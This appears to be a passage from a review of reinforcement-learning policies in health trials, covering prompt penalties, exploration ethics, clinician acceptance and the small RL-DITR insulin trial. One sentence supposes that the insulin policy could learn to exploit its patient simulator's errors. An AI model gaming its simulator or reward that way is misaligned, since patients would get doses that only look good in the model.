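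The pilot also put the constant part of a prompt's effect at minus 57 seconds, which would mean that prompts shorten brushing. The researchers considered this implausible and set it to zero. With nine people that is reasonable, but it affects safety. The prior has a standard deviation of 17 seconds, which makes an effect of minus 57 almost impossible, so if prompts really did shorten brushing, the program would need a lot of data to detect it.

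Everyone stayed on the starting policy until the first Sunday after the fifteenth participant had begun, which the team expected to take about five weeks. Waiting for fifteen participants rather than five prevented a few early participants from determining the policy for everyone else, and in simulations it changed average brushing by less than 0.2 seconds.

### The charge for frequent prompts

The reward includes a penalty for prompting too often. The program loses 80 points for a prompt if the person's recent brushing averages more than 111 seconds and they have had prompts at more than half of recent decision times. It loses 40 points if they have had prompts at more than 80% of them, however well they brush. A point is worth one second of brushing. Since the maximum is 180 seconds, a prompt can add at most about 69 seconds on average for someone who already averages 111. This gain is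 smaller than the 80-point penalty, so the program is effectively discouraged from ever prompting that person.

The program cannot implement this advice exactly. Its model has one weight for recent brushing and one for recent prompts, but none for the two combined, so it also applies part of the penalty to people who meet only one of the conditions. Someone who brushes well but has had few prompts may get fewer prompts than they should.

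Both penalties for prompting were initially 100 points. The team lowered them because pilot participants had brushed longer after receiving more prompts, which suggested that no penalty was needed. It kept some penalty because the implausible negative effect had come from the same nine people's data. The penalties probably applied rarely in the main trial, where three quarters of the values for recent brushing were at or below about 100 seconds. This may be because they deterred frequent prompting, or because people seldom came near the thresholds.

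The simulations behind these choices used data from 31 people who had received no prompts, so the team had to invent the prompts' effects. It assumed that a prompt would never reduce brushing in the session that followed. Such simulations can compare ways of sending helpful messages, but they cannot show how well the limits work against harmful ones.

### Weekly updates and shared data

Infrequent updates give staff time to notice a faulty model before the next one replaces it, and they simplify the statistical analysis. In simulations for the Oralytics trial, daily and weekly updates differed by at most about 0.2 seconds of brushing, partly because phones fetch new decisions only when people open the app. In a riskier trial, weekly updates could do harm, because a bad update would stay in force all week unless someone could withdraw it.

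The team also had to decide whether to pool everyone's data in a single model or give each participant a separate one. In a pooled model with 25 participants, each person contributes 14 of the week's 350 decisions. If 20 of them ignore morning prompts, the program will send fewer morning prompts to the other five as well. The lower bound keeps some prompts coming to those five.

After the trial, Trella and colleagues tested the decision to pool by simulating the trial 500 times with models of the 72 participants who had usable data. Average brushing quality was 69.72 seconds with pooling and 69.38 seconds without, each with a standard error of 0.047. The difference is too large to be simulation noise, but it is only a third of a second per session, or about 49 seconds over the 70 days. The standard error reflects only the number of simulated trials, not how well models of 72 people represent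 other patients. At the lower quartile, pooling made no detectable difference (43.05 seconds against 43.02).

The team concludes that pooling was worthwhile. Its simulations before the trial had shown a larger advantage for pooling, between 0.4 and 1.2 seconds, so the choice was sensible at the time. But a third of a second is a small gain for making every participant's treatment depend on everyone else's. The gap may be small partly because two fifths of the decisions are effectively coin tosses with or without pooling.

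### The sodium trial

Gonzalez and colleagues describe LowSalt4Life 2, a trial of a salt-reduction app in adults with high blood pressure. Its contextual bandit had quite different limits. When a participant's phone location showed that they had arrived at a grocery store or restaurant, the bandit decided whether to send a notification. Its reward was 1 if the participant opened the app within 30 minutes and 0 otherwise.

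| | Oralytics | LowSalt4Life 2 |
|---|---|---|
| Before learning starts | Prior from nine pilot participants | Notifications with a fixed probability of 0.8 for two months |
| Highest probability of a message | 0.8 | 0.95 |
| Policy updates | Every Sunday | Two and four months after each person enrols |
| Other people's data | One model for everyone | A shared model with adjustments for each person |
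| Charge for frequent messages | Yes | No |

According to *Patient and Clinician Attitudes Toward Mobile Health Apps*, the trial had 200 people in each of its two arms. After two months, a second randomisation moved half of those receiving notifications to the bandit. The registry entry, University of Michigan's *LowSalt4Life*, limits the primary and secondary outcomes to the first two months and treats the later data as exploratory. The bandit therefore could not affect the trial's main result, however badly it performed, but that result also cannot show whether the bandit helped.

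The higher ceiling gives the program more freedom but leaves fewer occasions without a notification for comparison. The team expected two to four decisions per person per week. At a probability of 0.95, the program would withhold only two to four notifications from each person during the four months under the bandit, far too few to learn how that person does without them. Partial pooling is a reasonable way to handle such sparse data, because each person's policy starts as the group's and moves away from it as their own data accumulate.

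The program also needed a rule for situations not covered by its data. If recruitment began in summer, for example, it would have no data for cold weather, so it could use its probability for cool weather instead. This substitution is harmless for a notification, but when a drug policy has no data for a state, a clinician should make the decision.

The team then checked whether the limits worked in practice by grouping decisions by intended probability and counting the notifications sent. In three groups, the share of decisions that led to a notification differed significantly from the intended probability, which the team judged acceptable. With at most 20 groups, chance alone would produce about one such difference, so the team should have explained why there were three.

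### Is exploration fair to participants?

Both trials kept some decisions random even after the program had estimated which action was better, so some participants were knowingly given what looked like the worse option. *Treatment, evidence, imitation, and chat* (2025) argues that this is an ethical rather than a technological barrier to training medical systems by reinforcement learning. A chess program can learn from a million lost games, but to learn in the same way who should take statins (drugs that lower cholesterol), engineers would have to give them to some patients at random, withhold them from others, and wait to see what happened.

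In this broad form, the objection would also rule out ordinary randomised trials, such as those in which doctors randomly assigned many thousands of patients to statins or a placebo while the benefit was uncertain. The objection is stronger against a program that keeps randomising after the answer is reasonably clear.

A program that doesn't explore can get stuck. In the simulations of *An Adaptive Control Approach to Treatment Selection for Substance Use Disorders* (2025), Thompson sampling explored well for one type of patient and poorly for another, apparently because its estimates became too certain too soon. Setting a minimum probability for each action prevents this. *Optimizing Digital Therapeutic Interventions* (Pulick, Carpenter and colleagues, 2026) proves, for its model of patient engagement, that a program can learn how a patient responds if a fixed share of actions in every stretch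 of the trial is random, however it chooses the rest. The error shrinks roughly with the square root of the number of decisions, so halving it takes about four times as many decisions. Researchers also need random choices for the later analysis, because without them the data have the same confounding as hospital records.

Researchers can calculate how much exploration a trial needs. *Power Constrained Nonstationary Bandits with Habituation and Recovery Dynamics* (2025) derives a minimum probability for each action from the statistical power the trial needs. It describes this minimum as higher than necessary, and suggests a lower one where the risks are greater or the trial can recruit more people. With a lower minimum, the trial needs more decisions, and the increase follows from the term π(1 − π) in the formula for the posterior. This table shows the increase for a trial that would need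 1,000 decisions if a fair coin chose each action, assuming that the worse action always has the minimum probability.

| Minimum probability | Expected prompts in 140 decisions | Decisions needed | Worse actions among them |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 70 | 1,000 | 500 |
| 0.2 | 28 to 112 | 1,563 | 313 |
| 0.1 | 14 to 126 | 2,778 | 278 |
| 0.05 | 7 to 133 | 5,263 | 263 |

Lowering the minimum probability of each action from 0.2 to 0.05 cuts each person's share of worse actions by three quarters, but the total number of worse actions falls by only about a sixth, because the trial needs over three times as many decisions. Recruiting more people mostly spreads the worse actions across more people. That is a good solution for prompts about toothbrushing, but if each worse action carries a real chance of serious injury, the trial will cause nearly as many injuries as before.

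### Why drugs are different

If a prompt would add 5 seconds to someone's brushing, withholding it one time in five shortens brushing by an average of 1 second per session. Pulick and colleagues point out that a recommendation can burden even someone who ignores it, but the person can mute the app. An insulin injection, by contrast, acts for hours and can't be withdrawn. With the rates in the earlier insulin example (low blood sugar in 2% of uses of one dose and 6% of the other), a minimum probability of 0.2 for each dose would cause about eight extra episodes per 1,000 decisions.

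A low minimum probability also protects patients less than it appears to when decisions are frequent. Suppose a program makes four decisions a day for five days and chooses an unsafe dose with a probability of 0.05 each time. The patient then has a 64% chance of receiving that dose at least once (1 − 0.95²⁰), so the trial has to remove unsafe doses from the program's options.

Developers of insulin policies have so far avoided exploration on patients. *Optimized glycemic control of type 2 diabetes with reinforcement learning* describes a policy that learned by trying doses on a computer model of patients before a feasibility trial with 16 real patients. A 2026 review, *Metabolic Responses to Exercise and Nutritional Strategies in Type 1 Diabetes*, still classes learned programs for mealtime insulin as research tools, not part of routine care.

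Exploration with drugs is easiest to defend when a program chooses at random between doses that the treating doctors would accept for that patient at that moment. The vasopressin trial in Utah and Idaho did something similar without a learning program by switching hospitals between two thresholds for starting the drug. A program limited to accepted doses would learn more slowly, and it could never discover that a dose outside normal practice is better. Testing such a dose requires a conventional trial, with the dose reviewed by doctors in advance.

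## Will patients and clinicians accept it?

A policy cannot help people who leave the trial, mute the app or ignore the advice. Acceptance can mean using a system, following its advice or approving of it, and people often do some of these without the others. For example, a patient may open every message but act on none, and a doctor may call a system useless but still change a dose after seeing its advice.

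| Kind of acceptance | Usual measure | What it misses |
|---|---|---|
| Agreeing to enrol | Share of invited people who join | Why the others refused |
| Staying | Share who finish the trial | People who stay for the payment or the free device |
| Opening messages | Share of messages opened, or of days with app use | Whether the person acts on them |
| Following advice | Adoption rate, or activity soon after a prompt | Whether the person would have done the same anyway |
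| Satisfaction | Ratings and interviews | People who left, and effects on behaviour |
| Trust | Questionnaires | Whether the advice deserves the trust |

These measures can differ widely in ordinary text-message programmes, which have no learned policy. In *Psychological health and wellness*, a study of supportive texts for doctors and medical learners in Canada, about 94% of the 88 respondents always or often read the messages, but only five people reported doing something beneficial as a result. *Acceptability of Four Intervention Components Supporting Medication Adherence* reports that 19 of 20 women with breast cancer found text messages acceptable, but only seven agreed that the messages would help them take their medication.

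It is also hard to tell whether people act because of a prompt. *Reinforcement Learning to Send Reminders at Right Moments in Smartphone Exercise Application* describes a pilot in which people reacted to 83.3% of reminders within 50 minutes, and two thirds of physical activities in the reminder week took place within five hours of a reminder. But two reminders a day can cover ten of a person's sixteen waking hours, so much of that exercise might have fallen in those hours by chance. The analysis also included only seven of the eleven people who registered.

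### High use and low satisfaction

*Smartphone App Using Reinforcement Learning for Obesity* (Kurisu, Yamamoto and colleagues, 2026) reports that all 20 participants completed the four-week pilot and that the median participant recorded their behaviour on 98.3% of days. Each evening, participants chose actions for the next day, such as eating fewer snacks, from a list. The program put the actions they were most likely to complete at the top.

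The program used Thompson sampling, with a separate model for each person. If someone had chosen an item *N* times and completed it *a* times, the program drew the item's score at random from a distribution with a mean of (*a* + 1)/(*N* + 2). An item chosen ten times and completed nine times has a mean score of 0.83, and an untried item outscores it about one time in six. After 24 completions in 25 attempts, that falls to about one time in 14. New items therefore reached the top less often as people kept completing familiar ones.

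Eight of the 20 participants said that towards the end they kept choosing the same few items at the top and found the app monotonous. The reward depended only on whether people completed an item, so the program favoured easy items whether or not they helped with weight loss. Kurisu and colleagues suggest retiring items that a person completes consistently. The payment of up to 20,000 yen (about $150) may partly explain the high use. Four weeks is also too short to learn whether bored users eventually leave.

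Project ReLearn, a year-long weight-loss trial run from Drexel University, had a clearer problem with acceptance. After a month of weekly group sessions, a reinforcement learning program decided each week whether a participant would get a group video session, a 12-minute call or only an automated message. Other software assembled the messages from a bank that the research team had prepared. Berry, Taylor and colleagues asked 40 participants how much the messages had helped them lose weight, and the mean rating was 2.67 out of 5 (*Automated Messaging Delivered Alongside Behavioral Treatment for Weight Loss*, 2023). Participants rated the messages highest for helping them understand their progress (3.28) and lowest for helping them try new strategies (2.38).

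In interviews, many participants called the messages impersonal or poorly tailored. Some felt nagged, and one described the repeated mention of a 4.4-pound gain as "a slap in the face". Others liked the short weekly summary and the reminder of their goals.

Acceptance was probably lower than the survey found, because it left out eight people who had already withdrawn. If all eight had given the lowest rating, the mean would have been 2.39. On the other hand, a message took the place of that week's contact with a counsellor, which was hard to match. Participants also lost weight on the programme as a whole despite the dissatisfaction, by an average of 6.7% among those surveyed at six months and 9.7% among those surveyed at twelve months.

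People who complain about message frequency may want more messages rather than fewer. In *Evaluating Causal and Noncausal Text Messages to Promote Physical Activity in Adults*, a pilot without a learned policy, 15 of 28 participants were dissatisfied with the frequency because they wanted more messages. A pilot should ask whether people got too many messages or too few, not just whether they were satisfied with the number.

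### AdaptRL has no published results

AdaptRL is a reinforcement learning tool that chooses up to three text messages a day about eating, activity and self-weighing. *Piloting a Reinforcement Learning Tool for Individually Tailoring Just-in-time Adaptive Interventions*, the registry entry from the University of North Carolina's Lineberger cancer centre, lists a 12-week pilot of the tool as completed with 19 participants. A later copy of the entry dates the study from 12 April to 18 August 2025. No results appear to have been published.

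A version of UNC Lineberger's entry from October 2023 sets out how the team planned to measure acceptance:

- the average number of messages delivered per person per day
- the share of days on which participants opened the web app
- the share of days on which they tracked calories, wore the activity tracker or weighed themselves
- the share of delivered messages that they marked as "liked"

The first measure shows whether the system ran, not whether anyone wanted the messages. A participant could score 100% on the third by wearing the tracker every day and ignoring every text. The fourth is stricter because it counts an unrated message the same as a disliked one, so a low score could mean either that people disliked the messages or that they didn't bother to rate them.

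The results will also depend on how the team counts people who leave. Suppose four of the 19 participants leave after three weeks, and everyone opens the app daily until they leave or finish. The share of days with app use is 84% if the team counts all 84 days for every participant, and 100% if it stops counting when someone leaves.

The trial excluded anyone who would not wear a Fitbit every day and anyone staff had reason to think would not adhere to the programme, so even a perfect result would describe people selected for their willingness.

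### Privacy and a program that changes

The more closely a program tailors its help, the more personal data its users have to disclose. *Sleep-inducing algorithms*, a review of AI support for shift workers, calls this the privacy–personalization paradox. It cites focus groups about a machine-learning assistant for physical activity, in which participants raised privacy concerns but generally felt that the benefits outweighed the risks. People with strong objections may never join such a group or trial, so a pilot should also ask those who decline to enrol why they did so.

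Patients may also wrongly believe that a person is monitoring their data. One ReLearn participant found it reassuring that "someone is behind the scenes watching", although software had assembled the messages. This misunderstanding does little harm in a weight-loss programme, but a patient with diabetes who believes that a nurse reads every glucose value may wait for a call about a dangerous reading that no nurse has seen.

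There is much less evidence about how people feel when the program treating them keeps changing. Berry and colleagues asked participants five questions, all about the messages, and did not ask whether they minded a program deciding who would see a counsellor. The Japanese app provides more relevant evidence, because its users noticed what the algorithm was learning and disliked the resulting monotony.

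Researchers need a comparison group to tell whether patients dislike the algorithm's choices or the messages themselves. DIAMANTE, a trial described in *Effectiveness of a Digital Health Intervention Leveraging Reinforcement Learning*, had a suitable design because one group got randomly selected texts and another got texts selected by the algorithm. In a pilot with two such groups, researchers could ask both the same questions about satisfaction.

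### Doctors who take part of the advice

Clinicians can also accept one part of a recommendation and reject another. In *Ignore, Trust, or Negotiate*, Sivaraman, Bukowski and colleagues (2023) rebuilt the AI Clinician on newer data from the same Boston hospital and showed its sepsis advice to 24 intensive-care clinicians. Each clinician thought aloud while making decisions about four real cases, the first without advice and the other three with it. The researchers chose cases in which the program's recommendation differed from what most doctors had done.

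The clinicians' choices for both fluids and vasopressors matched the program's 42% of the time with its advice and 33% of the time without it. A pilot that reported only the 42% would have exaggerated the program's influence, because most of that agreement would probably have occurred anyway. With so few decisions, the difference of nine percentage points is also too small to distinguish from chance.

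Seven clinicians ignored the advice throughout. Three accepted or rejected each recommendation as a whole, and two followed at least part of every recommendation. The largest group, twelve clinicians, did what Sivaraman and colleagues call negotiation. They might accept the fluids but not the vasopressor, change the dose, or agree with the vasopressor but first wait a couple of hours to see whether fluids worked.

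This is sensible, but it complicates the pilot. Estimates from old records apply to the combinations of fluids and vasopressors that the policy recommends, whereas a doctor who compromises between the recommendation and their own judgement gives a combination that neither would have led to alone. The team also needs a rule for counting adoption. If the policy recommends more of both drugs and the doctor increases only one, that could count as adopted, not adopted or half adopted.

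Some clinicians refused for good reasons. Eleven said they would first examine the patient further, for example with ultrasound or by raising the patient's legs to see whether fluids would help, and the program had no access to such findings. Others objected to the program's dose ranges, which included a fluid level of only 75 mL over four hours that one clinician compared to "sprinkling water on her". Eight expected the program to follow the usual guidelines and became sceptical when it did not, so a policy can gain acceptance simply by repeating current practice.

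### Explanations raise confidence more than they change decisions

Developers often add explanations in the hope that doctors will accept good advice and spot bad advice. Sivaraman and colleagues found that when a recommendation came with a chart of the measurements behind it, clinicians rated the advice 0.83 points higher for usefulness and 1.08 points higher for its effect on their confidence, on a seven-point scale. The chart did not make them agree with the program more often.

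A larger experiment, also based on the AI Clinician, had a similar result. In *Quantifying the impact of AI recommendations with explanations on prescription decision making*, Nagendran, Festor and colleagues (2023) asked 86 intensive-care doctors to each prescribe fluids and a vasopressor on a computer for 16 patients. For each patient, the doctor saw either no extra information, the doses other doctors had chosen, an AI recommendation, or an AI recommendation with an explanation.

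| Extra information | Average change in fluids (mL per hour) | Average change in vasopressor (micrograms per kilogram per minute) |
|---|---|---|
| Other doctors' doses | 70 (not significant) | 0.04 (not significant) |
| AI recommendation | 90 | 0.05 |
| AI recommendation with explanation | 85 | 0.05 |

The AI recommendation changed prescriptions, but adding an explanation had no measurable further effect. Doctors who rated the explanations as more useful did not follow the explained advice more closely. Senior doctors rated their likelihood of using such a system at 2.16 out of 5 on average, and less senior doctors at 2.55. Questionnaires alone would have missed the advice's influence on the group's prescriptions, because many of the doctors said they were unlikely to use the system.

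AI's influence on clinicians is dangerous when its advice is wrong. Nagendran and colleagues cite an experiment in which only 10% of 50 general practitioners disagreed with wrong AI advice about a skin problem. This is over-reliance, which means following advice that one's own judgment should have led one to reject. They also cite a study of psychiatric prescribing in which explanations did not stop doctors from being misled by deliberately poor recommendations.

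### The simulated ward

*Safety of human-AI cooperative decision-making within intensive care* (2025) tested whether doctors stop unsafe AI advice. In the study, 38 intensive-care doctors worked in a simulated ward with a mannequin, a working monitor, a paper chart and a nurse played by a member of the research team. Each doctor saw six patients with sepsis, which gave 228 trials. In each trial, the doctor assessed the patient and chose doses of fluids and a vasopressor for the next hour, then saw the AI's recommendation and could revise the doses. Finally, the doctor said whether they would stop a machine from carrying out the recommendation.

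The researchers had made up all the recommendations, which were safe in 152 trials and unsafe in 76. The unsafe ones were for far too much or far too little of one or both drugs. Doctors stopped 83% of the unsafe recommendations (95% confidence interval 75% to 91%) and 29% of the safe ones.

The abstract compares 92% for unsafe advice with 29% for safe advice, but only the 92% includes trials in which the doctor asked for a senior colleague's opinion. Doctors also asked for senior help after 36% of safe recommendations, so they stopped or escalated between 36% and 65% of safe recommendations, depending on how much the two responses overlapped. That range is the fair comparison with 92%, and the gap is much smaller than the one in the abstract.

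Counting escalation as catching an error also assumes that a senior doctor is available and will notice the error. Doctors with less than five years of intensive-care experience asked for a second opinion in 70% of trials, compared with 28% for more experienced doctors. The less experienced doctors stopped somewhat fewer unsafe recommendations themselves, although the difference could be due to chance. Their safety record may therefore look worse on night shifts, when senior colleagues are harder to reach.

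A colleague can also persuade a doctor to accept unsafe advice. In one unsafe trial per doctor, the nurse tried up to three times, following a script, to persuade the doctor not to stop the recommendation. Two of the 38 doctors, both junior, changed their minds and accepted it.

Even doctors who refused an unsafe recommendation may have moved towards it. The study measured influence as

(final dose − initial dose) / (advised dose − initial dose)

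which is 0 if the doctor ignores the advice and 1 if the doctor follows it completely. Suppose a doctor plans to give 0.10 micrograms of vasopressor per kilogram per minute, the program advises 0.30, and the doctor settles on 0.16. The influence is 0.3. An adoption rate would count this as a refusal, yet the patient gets 60% more of the drug than the doctor first intended.

Proportional influence on doses did not differ significantly between safe and unsafe advice. Because the unsafe doses were further from normal practice, the same proportional influence could produce a larger change. Vasopressor doses changed by an average of 0.08 after unsafe advice and 0.01 after safe advice. Fluids changed less after unsafe advice (40 mL per hour) than after safe advice (80 mL per hour). The doctors most affected by unsafe advice tended to ask for help, which gives some protection if help is available.

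The screen displayed four kinds of explanation with every recommendation. Nagendran, Festor and colleagues (2024), in *Eye tracking insights into physician behaviour*, analysed the gaze of 19 of the doctors. These doctors looked at the AI screen more when the advice was unsafe, but most of the extra attention went to the recommendation itself, not to the explanations. The sample was too small to rule out a modest effect. Doctors' ratings of an explanation's usefulness did not correlate with how much they looked at it, so ratings were a poor guide to behaviour, as in the earlier experiment.

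### High adoption is not a sign of safety

Suppose a policy makes 1,000 recommendations, of which 20 are unsafe, and doctors behave as they did in the simulated ward. They will stop about 17 of the unsafe recommendations and let about 3 through. They will also refuse about 284 of the 980 safe ones. The unsafe share falls from 2% of all recommendations to about 0.5% of those accepted, but only about one refusal in 18 stops an unsafe recommendation.

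The 284 refusals do patients no harm where the doctor's own dose is as good as the policy's. But if the policy improves care, doctors will block nearly a third of its benefit, and frequent disagreement may lead them to stop paying attention to it.

The adoption rate combines the two kinds of advice:

A = (1 − p)s + pu

where p is the share of recommendations that are unsafe, s the share of safe recommendations that doctors accept and u the share of unsafe ones that they accept. When p is small, u hardly affects the total. The following table applies the formula to the simulated ward and to two hypothetical hospitals, with 20 unsafe recommendations in 1,000 at each.

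| | Safe advice accepted | Unsafe advice accepted | Adoption rate | Unsafe recommendations carried out |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Simulated ward | 71% | 17% | 69.9% | 3 |
| Hospital with careful doctors | 95% | 17% | 93.4% | 3 |
| Hospital with uncritical doctors | 95% | 95% | 95.0% | 19 |

The uncritical doctors have the highest adoption rate but carry out about six times as many unsafe recommendations, so a high adoption rate does not show that doctors are using the advice safely. The adoption rates reported in studies of insulin advice have the same limitation.

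In practice, doctors may catch fewer errors than the 38 doctors in the study did. A dose that is 40% too high is harder to spot than an extreme one. The study doctors were under no time pressure, knew that nobody had tested the system prospectively, and got unsafe advice in a third of their trials. After several hundred reasonable recommendations on a busy ward, a doctor may check the next one less carefully. However, doctors at the bedside can also examine the patient repeatedly and see how they respond, which could make some errors easier to catch.

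### Measuring good and bad advice separately

A pilot should report separately how often clinicians accept good advice and how often they refuse bad advice. The second rate is difficult to measure on a ward because bad advice should be rare. If 2% of recommendations are unsafe, a pilot with 200 recommendations will contain about four, far too few to estimate how often clinicians refuse them. Researchers also cannot deliberately give dangerous advice about real patients.

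The team should therefore use a simulated ward before the pilot to test whether doctors refuse unsafe advice, with the real system's screen and the staff who will work with it. Some of the errors planted in the advice should be moderate, and most sessions should contain few or none, so that doctors don't learn to expect them. Interruptions and a queue of other patients would make the test more realistic. The team should record separately whether a doctor stopped the advice or only asked for help, for safe advice as well as unsafe.

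During the pilot, clinicians can write down their intended dose before they see the recommendation, as in the plan for the AI Clinician's shadow-mode study. Doing this for every decision would take time and might make them unusually careful, so the team could ask for it in a random sample of decisions.

Experts who don't know what the treating doctor decided should then judge whether each recommendation in the sample was acceptable. They should also review every refusal and the doctor's reason for it. For unusual advice, they should be able to answer "uncertain".

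## How much safety can a small trial establish?

Researchers in Shanghai trained RL-DITR, a policy for dosing insulin in hospital, on old records and then tested it in a trial with 16 patients. None of them had severe hypoglycaemia (dangerously low blood sugar). That result is compatible with a true rate of up to about 17%.

### How RL-DITR chooses a dose

When doctors start a patient on insulin, they titrate the dose, adjusting it step by step according to glucose readings. *Optimized glycemic control of type 2 diabetes with reinforcement learning* describes RL-DITR, a reinforcement learning system developed and tested on the records of 12,981 hospital patients with type 2 diabetes, covering 119,941 days of treatment.

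The system has two parts, a patient model and a policy. The patient model is a simulator that the team trained on the records. It divides the day into seven periods, from before breakfast to bedtime, and uses the patient's history and a proposed insulin dose to predict glucose in the next period. During training, the policy proposes a dose, the patient model predicts the result, and the two steps repeat. In use, the program simulates several sequences of doses for the coming day and recommends the one with the highest predicted reward.

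The reward depends only on glucose. As printed, its formula gives −1 at every glucose level, apparently because of a misplaced bracket. If the bracket is moved, the reward peaks at 1 when glucose is about 6.2 mmol/L and falls to roughly 0 at 3.9 and 10.0, the limits of the target range. Any reading below 3.9 or above about 12 gives −1. A reading of 2.0, at which a patient may lose consciousness, therefore gives the same reward as a reading of 3.8.

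The team also used supervised learning, in which a program learns to reproduce known answers, to keep the doses close to doctors' practice. Training minimises

L = L₁ + ε₁L₂ + ε₂L₃

where L₁ falls as the policy favours doses that earned high rewards in the records, L₂ does the same for simulated patients, and L₃ falls as the policy's doses get closer to those the doctors gave. Both weights, ε₁ and ε₂, were 1.

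Without L₃, the policy could learn to exploit the patient model's large errors. On patients held back from training, the model's glucose predictions were wrong by an average of 2.13 mmol/L. If a patient's glucose is about to fall to 3.5 mmol/L, a prediction that is too high by that amount would be about 5.6, well within the target range. L₃ is probably the more important safeguard, but it also limits how far the policy can improve on doctors. In the same records, the policy's doses differed from the doctors' by an average of only 1.1 units.

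### From old records to the bedside

The team first compared RL-DITR with 15 doctors, using the past records of 40 patients. Three specialists agreed on a reference for each of 226 insulin doses, and the team measured how far the recommendations from RL-DITR and the doctors were from it.

| | Average distance from the specialists' dose |
|---|---|
| Five junior doctors (1–3 years' experience) | 1.46 units |
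| Five intermediate doctors (4–7 years) | 1.27 units |
| RL-DITR | 1.18 units |
| Five senior doctors (8–20 years) | 0.95 units |

An average error of 1.18 units would rarely hurt anyone, but the largest errors are the most dangerous. About 81% of RL-DITR's recommendations changed the dose in the same direction as the specialists did and came within 20% of their dose. About 42 recommendations did not, and the average error does not show whether any of those were serious overdoses.

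Without knowing who had written each plan, the specialists also scored RL-DITR's plans above those of junior and intermediate doctors for effectiveness, safety and acceptability, and slightly below those of senior doctors. At another hospital, reviewers compared RL-DITR's plan with the treating doctor's plan in 40 cases. They preferred the RL-DITR plan 64.2% of the time, and 65.8% of the time when they repeated the review at least two weeks later. The safety score was only their guess about the risk of low blood sugar, because nobody had received the doses.

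The next step was a bedside study in May 2022. Endocrinologists (specialists in diabetes and other hormonal diseases) reviewed 40 of RL-DITR's plans for 20 hospital patients and could use the plans for treatment. At first they judged about 70% of the plans acceptable and adopted a smaller share. When they repeated the review after more than two weeks of working with the system, they adopted 77.5%. The team reports this as an increase of 31.25%, so the first adoption rate was about 46% if the increase is in percentage points, or about 59% if it is relative.

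The team interprets this increase as growing trust, but a higher adoption rate does not mean safer advice.

### Sixteen patients for five days

The trial ran from June to October 2022 in the endocrinology ward of Zhongshan Hospital, one of the hospitals that had supplied the training records. The 16 patients had poorly controlled type 2 diabetes but no acute complications or planned surgery. Doctors chose each patient's initial insulin regimen, and RL-DITR then recommended changes for up to five days. A doctor confirmed the regimen twice a day and could reject the advice.

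Average finger-prick glucose fell from 11.1 mmol/L in the first 24 hours to 8.6 in the last 24. Time in the target range, measured by a sensor worn on the skin, rose from 61.4% to 85.5%. Time below 3.9 mmol/L hardly changed, at 1.2% of the first day and 1.3% of the last, or about 18 minutes a day. No patient had severe hypoglycaemia, which the team defined as a finger-prick reading below 2.2 mmol/L or an episode requiring another person's help.

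Doctors adopted 90.2% of the recommendations. The trial therefore tested RL-DITR together with endocrinologists who rejected about one recommendation in ten, and those may have been the most dangerous ones. In the simulated intensive-care ward, doctors stopped 83% of unsafe advice. If RL-DITR alone would cause severe hypoglycaemia in 30% of patients, and the endocrinologists prevented 83% of those cases, the rate in the trial would be about 5%. The chance of seeing no cases in 16 patients would then be 43% (0.949¹⁶ ≈ 0.43).

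A trial without the doctors' veto would answer the question directly, but it would be unethical at this stage, so a pilot has to rely on expert review of the rejected doses.

Ward staff also checked glucose seven times a day, so they could treat a mild low before it became severe. However, no test was scheduled between bedtime and breakfast, so a brief severe low could go uncounted if the patient slept through it. A trial should therefore also count episodes from the sensor data.

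### Why the fall in glucose proves little

The 16-patient trial had no control group, so it cannot show how much glucose would have fallen with ordinary care. The team's sample-size calculation gives a good indication. The team assumed, from the literature and the hospital's earlier patients, that doctors alone would lower average glucose by 2.5 mmol/L from a starting level of about 11, which is the same as the fall with RL-DITR.

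Patients' glucose would probably improve in any such ward, for several reasons. The hospital provided standard meals at fixed times, and patients may have eaten differently before admission. Doctors had also admitted these patients because their glucose was too high. Glucose varies from day to day, so patients selected when it is high tend to have lower readings later (regression to the mean). Any competent doctor would also have raised an inadequate insulin dose.

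A program without reinforcement learning had a similar result at the same hospital. In Chen, Chen and colleagues (2023), *Real-time artificial intelligence assisted insulin dosage titration system for glucose control*, 23 patients followed the advice of iNCDSS, an insulin program that had learned from past doses, for about seven days. Their median glucose fell from 11.3 to 7.9 mmol/L. That study also had no control group and ran two days longer, so it does not show that iNCDSS is better. Still, because glucose fell this much without reinforcement learning, a large fall is not evidence that reinforcement learning caused it.

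The fixed meals affect the safety result too. Someone who takes mealtime insulin and then skips the meal can develop dangerously low blood glucose, which is much less likely when a hospital serves meals on schedule. The RL-DITR team acknowledges that the system would need to account for diet and physical activity outside hospital. Until it does, the absence of severe hypoglycaemia on the ward is weak evidence about the risk at home.

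### What no events in 16 patients can rule out

If each patient has a probability p of severe hypoglycaemia, the chance that n patients all avoid it is (1 − p)ⁿ. The usual upper bound is the value of p at which that chance is 5%:

p = 1 − 0.05^(1/n)

If none of 16 patients has an event, the upper limit on the true event rate, p, is 17.1%. At that rate, about one such trial in 20 would have no events. This doesn't mean that the rate is likely to be that high, only that the trial alone gives no strong reason to reject any lower rate. The limit is approximately 3/n, where n is the number of patients. This gives 18.8% here and gets more accurate as n grows.

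| Patients, none with an event | Highest rate still compatible (95% bound) | Chance of no events if the true rate is 1% |
|---|---|---|
| 16 | 17.1% | 85% |
| 75 | 3.9% | 47% |
| 299 | 1.0% | 5% |
| 2,995 | 0.1% | Practically zero |

A program that caused severe hypoglycaemia in 1% of patients would have an 85% chance of causing no cases in a trial of 16. To exclude a rate above 1%, a trial needs about 299 patients with no cases. If one patient has a case, the trial needs about 473 patients.

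Counting days instead of patients doesn't lower the upper bound on risk. Sixteen patients treated for five days make 80 patient-days, and no events in 80 days gives an upper bound of 3.7% per day. Over five days, that daily risk adds up to 17.1%, the same as before. Counting patients is also safer because the daily calculation assumes that the days are independent, whereas a patient with failing kidneys, for example, may be at high risk every day.

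The RL-DITR team calculated that it needed 13 patients to detect the expected fall in glucose and added three in case some dropped out. The calculation did not consider harms, which is normal for a feasibility trial, but it means that a trial of 16 patients could not establish safety.

Even a trial of 299 patients would give only an absolute rate of severe hypoglycaemia. Some patients have it under ordinary care, so doctors also need to know whether the program makes it more common. If 1% of patients had it under ordinary care, a trial would need about 2,300 in each group to have 80% power to detect a doubling to 2%.

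### The randomised trial tested a different program

*Real-Time AI-Assisted Insulin Titration System for Glucose Control* (Ying, Fan and colleagues, 2025) compared iNCDSS with senior endocrinologists in 149 patients at three Chinese hospitals. This larger trial was not a further test of RL-DITR, although it involved many of the same researchers, because iNCDSS does not use reinforcement learning. According to the trial's *Study protocol*, it uses XGBoost, which combines many small decision trees, each correcting errors left by the earlier ones. The developers trained it to imitate the doses that senior doctors chose. It has no reward and does not plan ahead.

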